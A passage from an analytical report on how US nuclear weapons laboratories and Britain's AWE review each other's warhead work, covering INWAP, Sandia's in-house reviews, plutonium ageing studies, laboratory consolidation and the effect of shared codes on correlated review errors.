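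Congress has barred the Secretaries from altering the director's letter, but it has not given the reviewers similar protection from the director. In 1983 Livermore's director, Batzel, could discourage Woodruff from correcting Teller's claims in writing. A director today cannot legally omit a Livermore team's results altogether, which is an improvement, but the reviewers still have no right of appeal like the one the Drell panel proposed in 1990.

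A director who misrepresented the reviewers would run some risk of being caught. Livermore helps manage the letter's distribution, so its staff would have a good chance of noticing. The red team, which includes Livermore experts, will have studied the Livermore teams' work, but it reports to the same director and submits its report in August, before the final letter is written.

Strategic Command provides a more independent route to the President. Its panel calls attention to disagreements with the laboratories, and its commander's letter also arrives unaltered. The panel meets in June, after the Livermore teams have given Los Alamos their preliminary findings, so it could ask about those findings.

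Some evidence suggests that disagreements do get through. GAO found that the Council's summary for the 2005 cycle highlighted two. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether the laboratories' scientific tools were adequate, and the directors and the commander differed over the long-term need for nuclear tests. NNSA and laboratory officials questioned whether the summary was worth the five months it took, but congressional staff told GAO that it helped them identify issues and compare conclusions from year to year.

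Those disagreements reached the President because each official signed a separate letter. A disagreement about a single warhead would be harder to see, because Livermore's director has a duty to assess only Livermore's own warheads. If a Livermore team thought Los Alamos was overconfident about the W88, the team's concern would formally reach the President through the Los Alamos director's summary. The simplest remedy would be to attach the team's own summary to the letter and forbid anyone to change it.

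### Whether low stakes soften the criticism

Current and former laboratory directors told the National Academies committee that INWAP works because it has no winner or loser. The results are for the director's use and do not decide who gets money, so the committee expected the technical exchanges to be more constructive. It also thought INWAP encouraged the laboratories to see the stockpile as a shared responsibility. If a problem appeared in a warhead, both laboratories would already have a working model of that warhead.

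These are good reasons, but the directors have a stake in INWAP. Earlier directors helped create it, and its reports go to the people who praise it. A director might like a review because it is useful or because it is gentle. But directors sign the letters personally and would be embarrassed if a fault Livermore could have found turned up a year later, so they have a strong reason to want real criticism.

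Low stakes probably make reviewers more candid but less thorough. In the competition, the prospect of winning made reviewers search hard but also gave them a reason to exaggerate. A Livermore team in the annual process has no reason to exaggerate, but it has less reason to keep searching when the first simulations look fine. The committee thought that scientists had another strong incentive to take part, since they learn more about their own subject by working through someone else's warhead. This is plausible for physicists who enjoy the work, though they would learn much the same from a friendly review as from a severe one.

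It's harder to predict how candid the reviewers will be. It's easier to tell a colleague about his mistake in private than in front of his customer. But Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads every year, so each might hold back in the hope that the other will do the same. They also share an interest in concluding that the stockpile is sound without nuclear tests, because their present work depends on that conclusion. Foster's panel was already worried in 1999 that the yearly process might become an exercise in looking good.

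The stakes are also higher than the directors' description suggests. The review awards no money, but a finding can lead to an investigation, an expensive repair or, in an extreme case, a recommendation for a nuclear test. A laboratory can also lose responsibility for a warhead it designed, as Los Alamos did when Livermore took over the W80. Reviewers at both laboratories will know this.

The public record does not show how well INWAP's reviewers find faults. The committee listed cases in which peer review had proved its worth, but credited none of them to INWAP. The Livermore teams may well have made important discoveries, but their findings go into classified letters. Even an official with full access would find it hard to judge how good the reviewers are from what they report, because serious faults are rare. Suppose that a serious hidden fault appears in a warhead type about once in 30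 years and that reviewers get one chance to catch it. A team that catches nine faults out of ten would still have about a 74 per cent chance of finding none in ten years. For a team that catches only three out of ten, the chance would be about 90 per cent, so in most decades neither team would find any.

NNSA could learn more by comparing what each team tells Los Alamos in April with what that team writes in December. Some objections will disappear in between, perhaps because Los Alamos showed they were mistaken or because the team dropped them to be polite. The team should have to write down the reason for each.

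## Sandia and Britain: review without an equal rival

The yearly cross-check depends on having two laboratories that can each model a complete nuclear explosive package. Sandia has no counterpart in the United States for its work on the non-nuclear parts of a warhead, and Britain has only one laboratory that designs warheads, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) at Aldermaston. Sandia and Britain have therefore had to find reviewers in other ways. Sandia can at least test most of what it builds, which may catch problems its reviewers missed.

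### Sandia's written rules

The end of nuclear testing changed much less for Sandia than for the other two laboratories. Its engineers still fly warheads with mock nuclear packages on real missiles and aircraft, and test complete systems on the ground. According to the National Academies committee, Sandia had stopped relying on underground nuclear tests before 1992.

Sandia still needs reviewers because new hardware has to work the first time it enters the stockpile. Full-system tests are also expensive, and tight budgets have led Sandia to replace some of them with computer simulation.

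NNSA's development manual requires formal reviews at the main stages of a weapon's development. Experts from Los Alamos, Livermore or AWE may take part if the subject fits their expertise. Sandia also runs its own reviews throughout the life of a product, and in September 2014 it finished documenting how to conduct them. The complexity and risk of the work determine how rigorous a review must be and who sits on the panel. Every panel must include people with recent, relevant experience who are independent of the product.

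Los Alamos and Livermore had no general rules like these. They had written procedures for the largest reviews, such as those for the annual assessment and life-extension programmes, and for faults found in the stockpile. When inspectors find a fault that could be serious, managers call in reviewers from outside the laboratory. For the many other reviews, the laboratories had no written guidance on when to hold one, whom to invite or what to do with the findings. The National Academies committee recommended that both adopt short written guidance.

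Sandia, which has no rival laboratory, therefore had the better review rules, probably because it needed them more. Los Alamos managers can get an independent opinion from Livermore, but Sandia managers have to decide who counts as independent.

When the committee questioned Sandia's staff on 23 September 2014, it learned that reviews of components and subsystems only occasionally included outside technical experts. Six days later, Sandia completed rules that called for broad participation by outsiders, so the committee could not tell whether the rules made a difference. It thought outsiders were scarce partly because Sandia had no American counterpart, a problem that rules could not fix.

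### Independent reviewers inside Sandia

In the 1980s Sandia set up a full-time team, the Surety Assessment Center, to assess its weapons independently of their designers. Surety is the weapons laboratories' word for safety, security and reliability combined. By 2014 an Independent Surety Assessment team was doing this work. Its members were Sandia experts who served for up to three years in a separate part of the organisation and reported to the laboratory director.

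This arrangement deals with one problem Woodruff had at Livermore, because a designer's manager cannot keep a finding from the director. It does less about shared assumptions, because the team had no members from outside Sandia. Members who expect to return to ordinary work there may also soon need the goodwill of the people they have assessed. Sandia also held some reviews with only outside members, who reported to NNSA and to a committee of Sandia's board.

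Sandia came closest to having a rival when its New Mexico and California sites worked separately. Each had its own management for nuclear weapons work, and in the 1990s Sandia relied on this separation for independent technical review. The California staff took pride in designing systems that differed from Albuquerque's, and the National Academies committee credited the competition with safety advances, including safer detonators. But the two sites shared component groups in Albuquerque, so they could check each other's systems much better than the shared parts.

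By 2015 Sandia had combined the work into one programme spread across both sites. The committee did not explain why, but it noted that Sandia had sometimes moved work to California because the staff there had too little work to keep up their design skills. A second team is expensive because it needs real work to stay expert. The committee wanted Sandia to bring back some of the old arrangement by having independent teams produce competing designs for its most important problems.

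### The error in the safety signal

A Sandia presentation to the National Academies committee described a mathematical error that the laboratory's own reviews had missed. The error concerned a safety signal in a warhead's arming, fuzing and firing system. Such a signal is a pattern that the weapon must receive before it can arm, and designers choose one that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A reviewer from AWE, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error. According to the committee, the Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

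Sandia's tests had not exposed the error. The committee did not publish the mathematics, but an invented example shows how tests could miss it. Suppose that designers calculate a one in a million chance that an accident will imitate the signal, and that the true chance is one in 100,000. Engineers who run 10,000 trials would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failures if the designers were right, and about a 90 per cent chance even though they are wrong. A set of trials without failures would therefore be very weak evidence that the calculation was correct, and safety would depend on someone checking it.

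Someone who had never worked on weapons systems could not have designed the warhead, so he was not a full peer in the committee's sense, but he could evidently do the mathematics. Far more people are qualified to review a narrow question like this one than work at the weapons laboratories, so Sandia's lack of an equal matters less.

It is unclear exactly why the outsider succeeded. He may have been a better mathematician than the earlier reviewers, or questioned a step that people at Sandia had long accepted. A mathematician from another Sandia department might have found the error too, but the in-house reviewers had more than one chance to find it. At Livermore, in-house critics of the X-ray laser spoke up before or alongside the rival laboratory, but nobody at Sandia seems to have noticed this error before he did.

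### What Sandia's own reviewers achieved

Sandia's best example of successful in-house review comes from the B61-12, the life-extension programme for the B61 bomb. Sandia needed to cut the programme's cost, so it formed review teams to consider reusing some of the old components. The teams found a new option that, according to Sandia, saved more than $1 billion.

Sandia reported this figure in June 2014, while the programme was still under way, so it was presumably an estimate of what a more expensive plan would have cost. The teams were also looking for a cheaper option rather than for mistakes. People who know the old parts well are good at deciding which ones to keep, but that familiarity makes it harder for them to notice a wrong assumption that everyone has accepted.

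In-house reviewers at the laboratories also found deteriorating parts, but these were not always fully repaired. In one case the production team was not convinced that a repair was worth the money, and someone suggested to the committee that a more rigorous review would probably have persuaded the team. Sandia's presentation on that occasion was about the igniter for a small rocket motor on the B61. In other cases the Air Force or the Navy declined to act on reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. A laboratory that counts only the problems its reviewers find will therefore overestimate how much the reviews improved the weapons.

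### How Britain reviews its warheads

Britain's main outside reviewers sit on the Nuclear Research Advisory Council, which the government has recently renamed a committee. The Ministry of Defence set it up in 1996, the year Britain signed the test ban treaty. Its members examine AWE's warhead programme and advise the ministry's chief scientific adviser and senior officials. They have security clearances, and the government keeps their names secret. Knight reviewed the council for the ministry in *Triennial Review Report* (2014) and described its members as "critical friends". Some had worked at AWE or the ministry for many years, and others came from outside. Knight, a physicist who had previously chaired another of the ministry's advisory bodies, thought the balance was about right.

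In 2014 the council had eight members and a chair, who each worked 12 to 16 days a year. Together that came to perhaps half to two-thirds of one full-time scientist's working year. Under the government's current guidance, *Nuclear Research Advisory Council*, updated in January 2026, members typically work 20 to 50 days. Even with that much time, they could not build their own computer model of a warhead and compare its results with AWE's, as a Livermore team does for Los Alamos.

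Britain also had an Independent Peer Review Group, which carried out what Knight called deep dives into particular options. This was the part of the British system most like a technical peer review, but several people told Knight that it had been "relatively dormant in recent years". The group worked for the team responsible for strategic weapons at the ministry's procurement centre and had only a loose connection with the council. Knight recommended that the ministry clarify how the two bodies should work together and use the group for urgent questions.

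The council's advice led to changes, but Knight found that the council had repeated some recommendations from year to year, especially about the shortage of qualified nuclear staff. Some people he interviewed wanted the ministry to respond formally to each recommendation. Knight acknowledged that his evidence came from people inside the defence nuclear community because the work was classified.

Public accounts give no sign that AWE keeps rival design teams to check each other. Its most obvious substitute for an equal laboratory is in the United States. The two countries have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a mutual defence agreement since 1958, and after 1962 Britain tested its nuclear weapons jointly with the United States in Nevada. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes a continuing scientific exchange between AWE and all three American laboratories,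 including recent work on the W93, a possible new American warhead. Los Alamos says the exchange helps each country understand its own stockpile better. The exchange is looser than the yearly cross-check between Los Alamos and Livermore.

American experts are probably the best reviewers Britain could get. They could have done the work themselves, and they are not competing with AWE for a British contract. But the two countries have shared so much, including a test site, that an American may accept the same assumptions as the British designer. The safety signal shows that British review of American work can be effective, but there is no comparable public account of an American finding a British error.

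Britain will soon depend on its reviewers more than before. AWE is designing a new warhead and, according to Prospect, has never built one without being able to validate the design in a nuclear explosion. TWZ's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead* reports that the government intends to rely instead on supercomputers and experiments, including work at AWE's Orion laser, which American laboratories also use.

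### Two disagreements about plutonium

The reviews of plutonium at Los Alamos and Livermore show what an equal rival can do and where an outsider can do better. The first disagreement was over plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature. The laboratories narrowed their disagreement by comparing how well their models fitted the data. Only another laboratory with its own equation of state could have joined this comparison as an equal.

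The second disagreement was over how plutonium ages. Plutonium is radioactive, and as its atoms decay they damage the surrounding metal. This matters in the pit, the plutonium core of a hydrogen bomb's first stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that if the first stage produces too little energy, the second stage, which supplies most of a large bomb's energy, fails completely.

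Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much to worry about the ageing of pits, and both were designing experiments to find out. Their rivalry had made the disagreement visible, but someone with experience of nuclear fuel and none of weapons suggested an approach that neither laboratory had thought of. Both adopted it, and it improved their understanding of how ageing affects pits. People who work with reactor fuel have long studied what radiation does to metals, so the suggestion may have been ordinary in that field.

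The evidence for this story is thin. The committee heard it in a general discussion with Livermore's staff in November 2014 and did not name the person or the method. But Livermore had little reason to invent the story, since it credits an outsider.

### JASON's study of ageing

Outsiders kept reviewing the work on ageing. In 2006, when a study raised the estimated lifetime of most pits, the JASON advisers put the minimum lifetime of those pits at more than a century. In 2019 JASON wrote a two-page letter urging the government to resume pit production "expeditiously". The letter (JASON 2019) reached Congress with the laboratories' responses attached.

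NNSA began a ten-year research plan on ageing in 2021. Congress required reviews of the plan's progress every two years until the end of 2030, under a section of the U.S. Code, *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*. Congress also commissioned a new study from JASON, which finished it in March 2026.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines the end of a pit's lifetime as when ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, so lifetimes differ from one weapon to another. Tests before 2010 showed no harmful change in plutonium as old as that in the stockpile, partly because the metal itself repairs some of the damage. Later tests showed some effects of ageing. JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far "do not call into question present weapons performance." It expected the laboratories to deliver updated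 estimates of margin and uncertainty for each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

JASON was wary of statistical studies that look for ageing in old test data. Nobody designed those tests to measure ageing, and many things varied at once. For example, if the older pits in a set of tests also came from a different design, a weaker result could be due to age or design. JASON called some of these analyses "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and wanted rigorous external peer review of them. A reviewer from the other design laboratory would work from the same test record.

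NNSA initially withheld these conclusions from the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of new pit production, requested the study's unclassified summary under the Freedom of Information Act. NNSA sent a version with both pages of text blank, according to the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). Liang (2026) reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that NNSA released the summary's text on 7 August but withheld the full report.

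Both sides of the argument over new pits can cite the summary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the summary casts doubt on NNSA's claim that the country urgently needs new pits to replace ageing ones. That seems right about urgency, but JASON also recommended establishing the capacity to make pits in case ageing becomes a problem later, and did not say in the summary how many the country needs.

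NNSA was planning to make 80 pits a year, 30 of them at Los Alamos, so the agency and one of the laboratories studying ageing both had a stake in what the studies found. This is a good reason to have outside reviewers. But NNSA also controlled whether anyone could read what the reviewers wrote, and in July it withheld two unclassified pages that were mostly reassuring about the stockpile.

### What the laboratories could tell the committee

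The National Academies committee judged in 2015 that peer review at all three laboratories was generally "healthy and robust". Each laboratory conducts about 800 reviews a year, though the figure is rough because two of them included assessments of foreign weapons and the third did not. It also measures effort rather than results.

The National Academies committee found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. It attributed this to the skill of the laboratories' teams, who usually get things right, and to the fact that much of a review's benefit comes before the reviewers arrive. Designers who must defend a calculation go through it again and may notice that something looks wrong. The committee thought expert designers were more likely to find their own mistakes this way than reviewers were to find them, and that this preparation might be the most important benefit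 of review.

This is plausible, and it would partly explain why the record contains so few corrections. But nobody counted the mistakes that designers found while preparing, so the committee could not compare them with the ones reviewers found. The explanation also flatters the designers who gave evidence. If it is correct, it weakens the case for an equal rival, because an in-house review makes people prepare too. A rival might still make them prepare more carefully, as the Los Alamos team had reason to do when it knew that Livermore was examining the W76.

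The committee also looked for problems that peer review had missed and reported no clear examples. Its own account of the safety signal seems to contradict this, since Sandia's in-house reviewers had missed the error. Presumably the committee counted the case as a success because another reviewer eventually caught it. Counting this way treats a mistake that one review misses as a success for peer review if a later review finds it, and leaves out mistakes that nobody finds.

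The lack of known failures is better evidence for Sandia than for the other two laboratories. If Sandia's reviewers approve a faulty radar, a flight test may expose it within a few years, but if Livermore's reviewers overlook a weakness that appears only during a nuclear explosion, nobody may ever find out. The committee pointed out that nuclear testing would have found few, if any, of the problems in its examples. That is a good reason to have reviews as well as tests, but it is little help in estimating how many weaknesses that only a nuclear explosion would reveal are missed by reviewers.

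The National Academies committee held some classified meetings, and its members had clearances to discuss technical details. It knew more than it could publish, so readers have to trust its judgement. But the laboratories could still influence what it heard, because the committee sent its questions in advance and each laboratory then arranged the speakers and topics. Senior managers from all three laboratories attended the meetings. A young engineer who knew of an embarrassing failure would have had little chance to raise it and good reasons not to.

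Sandia's account of an error that its own reviews missed is probably true, because Sandia gained nothing by admitting it. The $1 billion saving is less certain, because Sandia had a strong incentive to choose its most impressive figure. Neither example shows how often in-house reviewers succeed or fail.

Without publishing any secrets, the laboratories could estimate how many faults their reviews miss. They could give the same piece of work to an in-house panel and an outside panel, and keep the two apart until both had reported. Suppose the in-house panel finds 12 faults and the outside panel finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The outside panel found half of the in-house panel's faults, so if the panels are independent, it probably found about half of all the faults, or 10 of about 20. Together the panels found 16, so both probably missed about four.

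The estimate would be too low if both panels tended to notice the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, because their lists would then overlap more than they would by chance. Outsiders with different training, like the reviewer from AWE, would make the estimate more reliable than a second panel of Sandia engineers would. Sandia could also check the estimate later against the faults found in its tests, which Los Alamos and Livermore could not do for a nuclear explosion.

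## Consolidation: merger plans, contractors, codes and staff

A review by a second laboratory is most useful when the two laboratories tend to make different mistakes. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed for work, trained their own designers and wrote their own computer codes, so they had more reasons to differ than they do now. Since nuclear testing ended, the government has considered moving Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos, hired overlapping groups of companies to run the two laboratories and encouraged their scientists to share codes. The designers who took part in nuclear tests have also been retiring.

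### The Galvin task force

In February 1995 a task force advising Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, chaired by former Motorola head Robert Galvin, proposed that Livermore give up most of its weapons work. The task force expected arms control agreements to reduce the stockpile to about 5,000 weapons and saw no need to build new ones. It thought the laboratories overlapped most in weapons design, and Livermore was responsible for only four of the eleven designs then in the stockpile.

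Under the plan, Livermore would transfer its work on nuclear materials and its responsibility for warheads over about five years, if conditions such as progress on a test ban allowed. It would keep enough design skill to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, support the intelligence agencies and take part in laser experiments. It would also continue reviewing Los Alamos's work for several years while the government developed other forms of independent review. The task force accepted that an ageing stockpile would always need independent assessment, but it believed there were many ways to provide this and that the need for review did not by itself justify a second design laboratory.

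This was a reasonable argument. Checking Los Alamos's calculations does not take a laboratory of several thousand people, and reviewers with no warheads of their own would have had less reason to disparage a rival's. But they would have had fewer chances to discover that their own methods were wrong, because they would not have had to explain new inspection results every year, as Livermore physicists who look after a warhead do. This would probably have mattered little for a few years, but more once the government had to replace reviewers who had learned the work by doing it.

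### Why the government kept both laboratories

According to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*, O'Leary was at first "favorably disposed" to the plan. She changed her mind after finding that it would save just under $50 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the roughly $4 billion the government proposed to spend maintaining the stockpile in fiscal year 1996. She said that keeping all three laboratories "is the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing."

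The Defense Department also wanted a second opinion. *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, quotes O'Leary as saying that the military "was not comfortable" without a review function independent of Los Alamos. Livermore would provide that review. The Defense Department did not run either laboratory, so its request is better evidence that review was a real reason than the Energy Department's own statements. However, O'Leary reported the request while explaining why she had reversed herself.

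President Clinton announced the decision on 25 September 1995. In his *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories* (Clinton, 1995), he called the "continued vitality" of all three weapons laboratories essential to confidence in the stockpile. He also said he had been able to seek a complete test ban because the Energy Secretary and the laboratories' directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without testing. The directors therefore had considerable influence, since Clinton needed their assurances for his treaty while he was deciding whether to keep their laboratories.

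Some Republicans in Congress criticized the decision. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said it "had to do more with politics than with science or defense." Roscoe Bartlett complained that the Energy Department had evaluated its own programmes. That was only partly fair, because the White House directive based the decision on a joint study by the Energy and Defense Departments. Galvin called the decision "a judgment call".

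AIP reports that a University of California advisory panel had recommended keeping all three laboratories for about ten years, because scientists did not yet have a well-developed way to vouch for warheads without testing. The university ran both design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, so its panel was hardly neutral. The panel's reasoning implied that the case for keeping Livermore would weaken as the science improved, but when the ten years ended in 2005, the two had just begun competing to design a new warhead.

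The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic outside government, argued in 1996 that peer review between the two laboratories served more to protect each other's programmes and funding than to provide objective criticism, and it wanted Livermore's weapons work moved to Los Alamos. Mello (2014), writing for the same group, accepted that peer review was good but objected to "excessive duplication of resources and expenses". The history only partly supports the group. Los Alamos had badly damaged Livermore's X-ray laser programme in the 1980s, and the reviews of the Reliable Replacement Warhead left too much resentment to look like mutual protection. But neither laboratory had much reason to argue that the country needed less weapons work.

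On the task force's schedule, Livermore would have finished transferring its warheads around 2000. The government could then hardly have asked it to take over the W80 in 2001, and another laboratory would have had to build the second set of computer models for today's yearly cross-check.

### Who runs the laboratories

The University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore from their founding, so for half a century the two rivals had the same manager. In 2004 Congress ordered the government to open both contracts to competition. A new company, Los Alamos National Security, took over Los Alamos in 2006, and another, Lawrence Livermore National Security, took over Livermore in 2007.

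The new companies had nearly the same owners. According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012), the University of California, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS had shares in both. Battelle, a research organisation, had a share only in Livermore's. The laboratories had previously shared their entire management, so the change made them slightly more separate.

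The new contracts changed the laboratories' costs more than their separation from each other. The university's yearly fee for each laboratory had been less than $10 million. To attract industrial bidders, NNSA raised the fees to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore. Pension contributions also rose, and Los Alamos had to start paying a New Mexico tax. The Research Council estimated that the changes added around $100 million a year to each laboratory's costs, although estimates for Livermore alone ranged from $70 million to $130 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, the new contracts cost the two laboratories together more than twice what O'Leary had expected to save by moving Livermore's weapons work.

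The higher fees could in principle have weakened review, because a firm with a share in both laboratories' fees might prefer that neither embarrass the other. About 70 per cent of Livermore's fee depended on performance, but at each of the three laboratories typically no more than a tenth of the performance fee was tied specifically to the quality of science and engineering. A contractor would therefore have earned little for finding a serious fault in the other laboratory's warhead.

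The Research Council's committee asked for examples of fees distorting scientific decisions and received none. It heard from 38 employees at Los Alamos and 42 at Livermore, and it held public sessions at both laboratories, which managers agreed not to attend. This is fairly good evidence that contractors were not openly interfering, but weaker evidence about subtler effects, because only ten people spoke at the public sessions and the committee relied partly on the laboratory directors' assurances about their motives. The committee was also studying scientific quality in general, not how severely the laboratories reviewed each other.

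The committee found a "broken relationship" between the laboratories and the government. After failures of safety, security and business practice at Los Alamos, NNSA had begun to supervise all three laboratories in great detail. In 2012, Lab Manager summarised the committee's view that the change of contractors was stressful and expensive but "not the root cause". The committee's best evidence was that many of the worst problems also appeared at Sandia, which had kept the same contractor since 1993. The comparison is imperfect because NNSA oversaw all three laboratories and could have carried habits from one to another, but it makes the contracts an unlikely main cause.

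The broken relationship probably affected review more than the fees did. The committee found that getting approval had sometimes become so burdensome that it discouraged experiments, which Los Alamos and Livermore need to settle disagreements without nuclear tests. It also described a case in which NNSA headquarters tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgement about how to do a task. If headquarters prescribes the same method to both laboratories, they may agree because they followed the same instructions.

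After 2007, four organizations had a share in the contractors at both laboratories. When Triad took over Los Alamos in 2018, it included only two of the five that had owned Livermore's contractor in 2012, the University of California and Battelle. The laboratories shared management most during the Cold War, when their rivalry was also strongest, which suggests that a shared contractor matters less than whether designers compete and use different methods.

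### What shared codes do to a second review

By 2015 many staff and managers were moving between the laboratories, and the government was encouraging them to cooperate, including by sharing codes and methods of analysis. The National Academies committee reported that some observers feared this would compromise the laboratories' independence. The laboratories still used different codes at the time, so the concern was about where the trend might lead.

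A hypothetical example shows why the observers had reason to worry. Suppose a Los Alamos team and a Livermore team examine the same warheads, which contain 1,000 faults, and each team misses 20 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, Livermore will miss 20 per cent of the 200 faults that Los Alamos missed. Both teams will then miss the same 40 faults, or 4 per cent of the total.

Now suppose that both teams use a code with the same wrong assumption. A fault that Los Alamos misses is then more likely to be one that Livermore misses too. Such mistakes are called correlated errors, and statisticians measure the tendency with a correlation, written ρ. Here it is 0 if the teams' misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. If each team misses a proportion p, the proportion that both miss is

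p² + ρp(1 − p).

The p² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. When ρ is 1, the formula reduces to p, because the second team finds nothing that the first team missed. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, it gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The two teams then miss the same 120 faults, three times as many as they would if their mistakes were independent.

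Each team in this example still finds 800 faults, so a manager who looked at either team's results alone would see no change. Comparing the two lists could be even more misleading, because the correlated teams would share 720 faults where independent teams would share 640, and the larger overlap looks like reassuring agreement. The method of estimating missed faults from the overlap between two panels would put the total at 800 × 800 ÷ 720, or about 889. Since the teams found 880 between them, a manager would conclude that about nine remained when there were really 120.

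Sharing a code may still improve each laboratory's own work, because more users will find more of its errors. Suppose it cuts the share of faults each team misses from 20 to 15 per cent but raises the correlation between their misses from 0.2 to 0.6. The share that both miss then rises from 7.2 to 9.9 per cent. A director who judges a shared code by how much it helps his own staff could therefore approve a change that leaves more faults in the stockpile.

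A less expert reviewer can also be the better choice. If one reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults and a second misses 40 per cent, but their mistakes are independent, together they miss 8 per cent. Two teams that each miss 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, together miss 12 per cent. This may help explain how the reviewer from AWE found the error in Sandia's safety signal.

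The real correlation between Los Alamos and Livermore would be very hard to measure, because it depends on faults that neither has found. Their shared test data probably keep it well above zero even without shared codes.

### Staff who change laboratories

The National Academies committee advised the laboratories' directors to monitor who sits on review panels, which is sensible when people change employers. A designer who moves from Los Alamos to Livermore may later have to review a warhead he worked on or one his friends designed. He may also be an unusually good critic, because he knows which parts of the design people at Los Alamos argued about. Goodwin had to relearn his trade when he moved to Livermore in 1985, so a designer who changed laboratories then could have compared two quite different ways of working. If the laboratories become more alike, designers who move will bring less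 new knowledge with them.

The committee had some direct experience of such moves. One of its members, Michael Anastasio, had directed Livermore before he directed Los Alamos.

A panel made up only of people who have never worked at Livermore could still repeat Livermore's mistake if both laboratories ran the same code. The committee's recommendation that the laboratories keep independent design capabilities, with different approaches and methods, is therefore more important than its advice about panels. The committee acknowledged that keeping these capabilities independent would cost money but thought the benefits would probably be greater.

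That spending may be difficult to protect. Clinton's 1995 directive told agencies to eliminate unnecessary duplication among their laboratories, and officials have good reasons to want that. But the duplication between two codes that do the same job is deliberate, and an auditor could easily mistake the second code for waste. The laboratories could defend the second code better if they recorded each disagreement between the two and what they learned by investigating it.

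### Designers without test experience

The National Academies committee was more worried about design than about review. It found that the two laboratories had not held a full design competition since 1992. Besides the Reliable Replacement Warhead, they had studied a warhead for a new cruise missile and a family of warheads that both the Navy and the Air Force could use on their missiles. Neither study went beyond computer simulations. NNSA and the Air Force paused the shared-warhead programme in 2013.

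In January 2016 the committee's co-chairs, Paul Peercy and Jill Dahlburg, told Congress that everyone who had designed and built the weapons in the stockpile had retired or soon would. A physicist who was 28 at the last nuclear test, in 1992, turned 62 in 2026, so few people with test experience can be left.

Test experience helps a reviewer because it shows how often confident predictions fail. The committee wrote that people at the laboratories had seen "the many ways in which nature confounded the best predictions". Younger designers know about those surprises from records and have never had a test prove their own predictions wrong. Both laboratories train them partly on the same archive of old tests.

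Losing the older designers could therefore make each laboratory's reviewers less able and more alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that each team now misses 30 per cent of faults instead of 20, and that the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Then 19.5 per cent of faults would get past both teams, so the two laboratories together would provide little better protection than one experienced team used to provide alone.

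The committee hoped the prototype competitions it recommended, perhaps one every five years, would restore some of this experience. It imagined a few dozen laboratory staff working on each one, with more in the first year. It thought the extra cost would be modest, because the laboratories' research budgets already paid for much of the work.

However, the committee wanted each prototype to be close enough to a proven design that experts would expect to certify it without a nuclear test. This requirement, like the one for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, would discourage unfamiliar ideas. The competitions would therefore probably do more to keep designers skilled than to make the two laboratories think differently.

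### How formal review grew

As competition declined, the government and the laboratories added rules for review. In 2000 the Nuclear Weapons Council set out a process for managing a warhead from concept to retirement, and in 2004 NNSA formalised the steps for life-extension programmes. When designers are choosing among options, NNSA must set up an interlaboratory review team, which can include experts from the other design laboratory and the Defense Department. The reviewers and designers then agree on when to hold reviews and how to document them. Congress added the red teams, the laboratories added INWAP, and Sandia wrote down its own procedures.

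The National Academies committee valued written procedures partly because the older designers were leaving. Someone who remembers a failed test knows when to ask for another opinion, and a written rule can prompt a younger designer to do the same. Rules also make it harder for a busy manager to skip a review or choose only friends as reviewers. But they cannot make the reviewers independent. A Los Alamos panel required to examine a Livermore design may still approve a mistake because its members share the designers' mistaken belief.

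The laboratories' work for other agencies may do more to supply reviewers. In fiscal year 2013 federal agencies outside the weapons programme gave NNSA's weapons complex $1.656 billion for research, which made up 36 per cent of Sandia's budget, 18 per cent of Livermore's and 9 per cent of Los Alamos's. The committee expected these projects to enlarge the pool of qualified reviewers among the laboratories' own scientists and their defence and intelligence customers. Many of these people could check radar or materials calculations without sharing warhead designers' assumptions, though few could judge a complete nuclear explosive package.

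### The warheads of the 2030s

Los Alamos and Livermore have more design work in 2026 than they had when the committee reported. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress in April that W87-1 production should begin in the early 2030s and W93 production in the mid-2030s. Livermore is designing the W87-1 for the Air Force's new land-based missile, and Los Alamos is designing the W93 for the Navy's submarines. Livermore is also responsible for the W80-4, a refurbishment of the cruise missile warhead it took over from Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Nuclear Stockpile*, the plants have made all the W80-4 components planned for fiscal year 2026, and the target for the first complete warhead is the end of fiscal year 2027.

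This should give a new generation of designers the practice that the National Academies committee wanted, including seeing a design through to production. But each laboratory has its own warhead, so its designers do not have to compare their work with a rival design for the same requirement. Peer review now has to provide that comparison. Los Alamos is the natural reviewer of the W87-1, and Livermore of the W93, but both laboratories will want their most experienced people to work on their own programmes.

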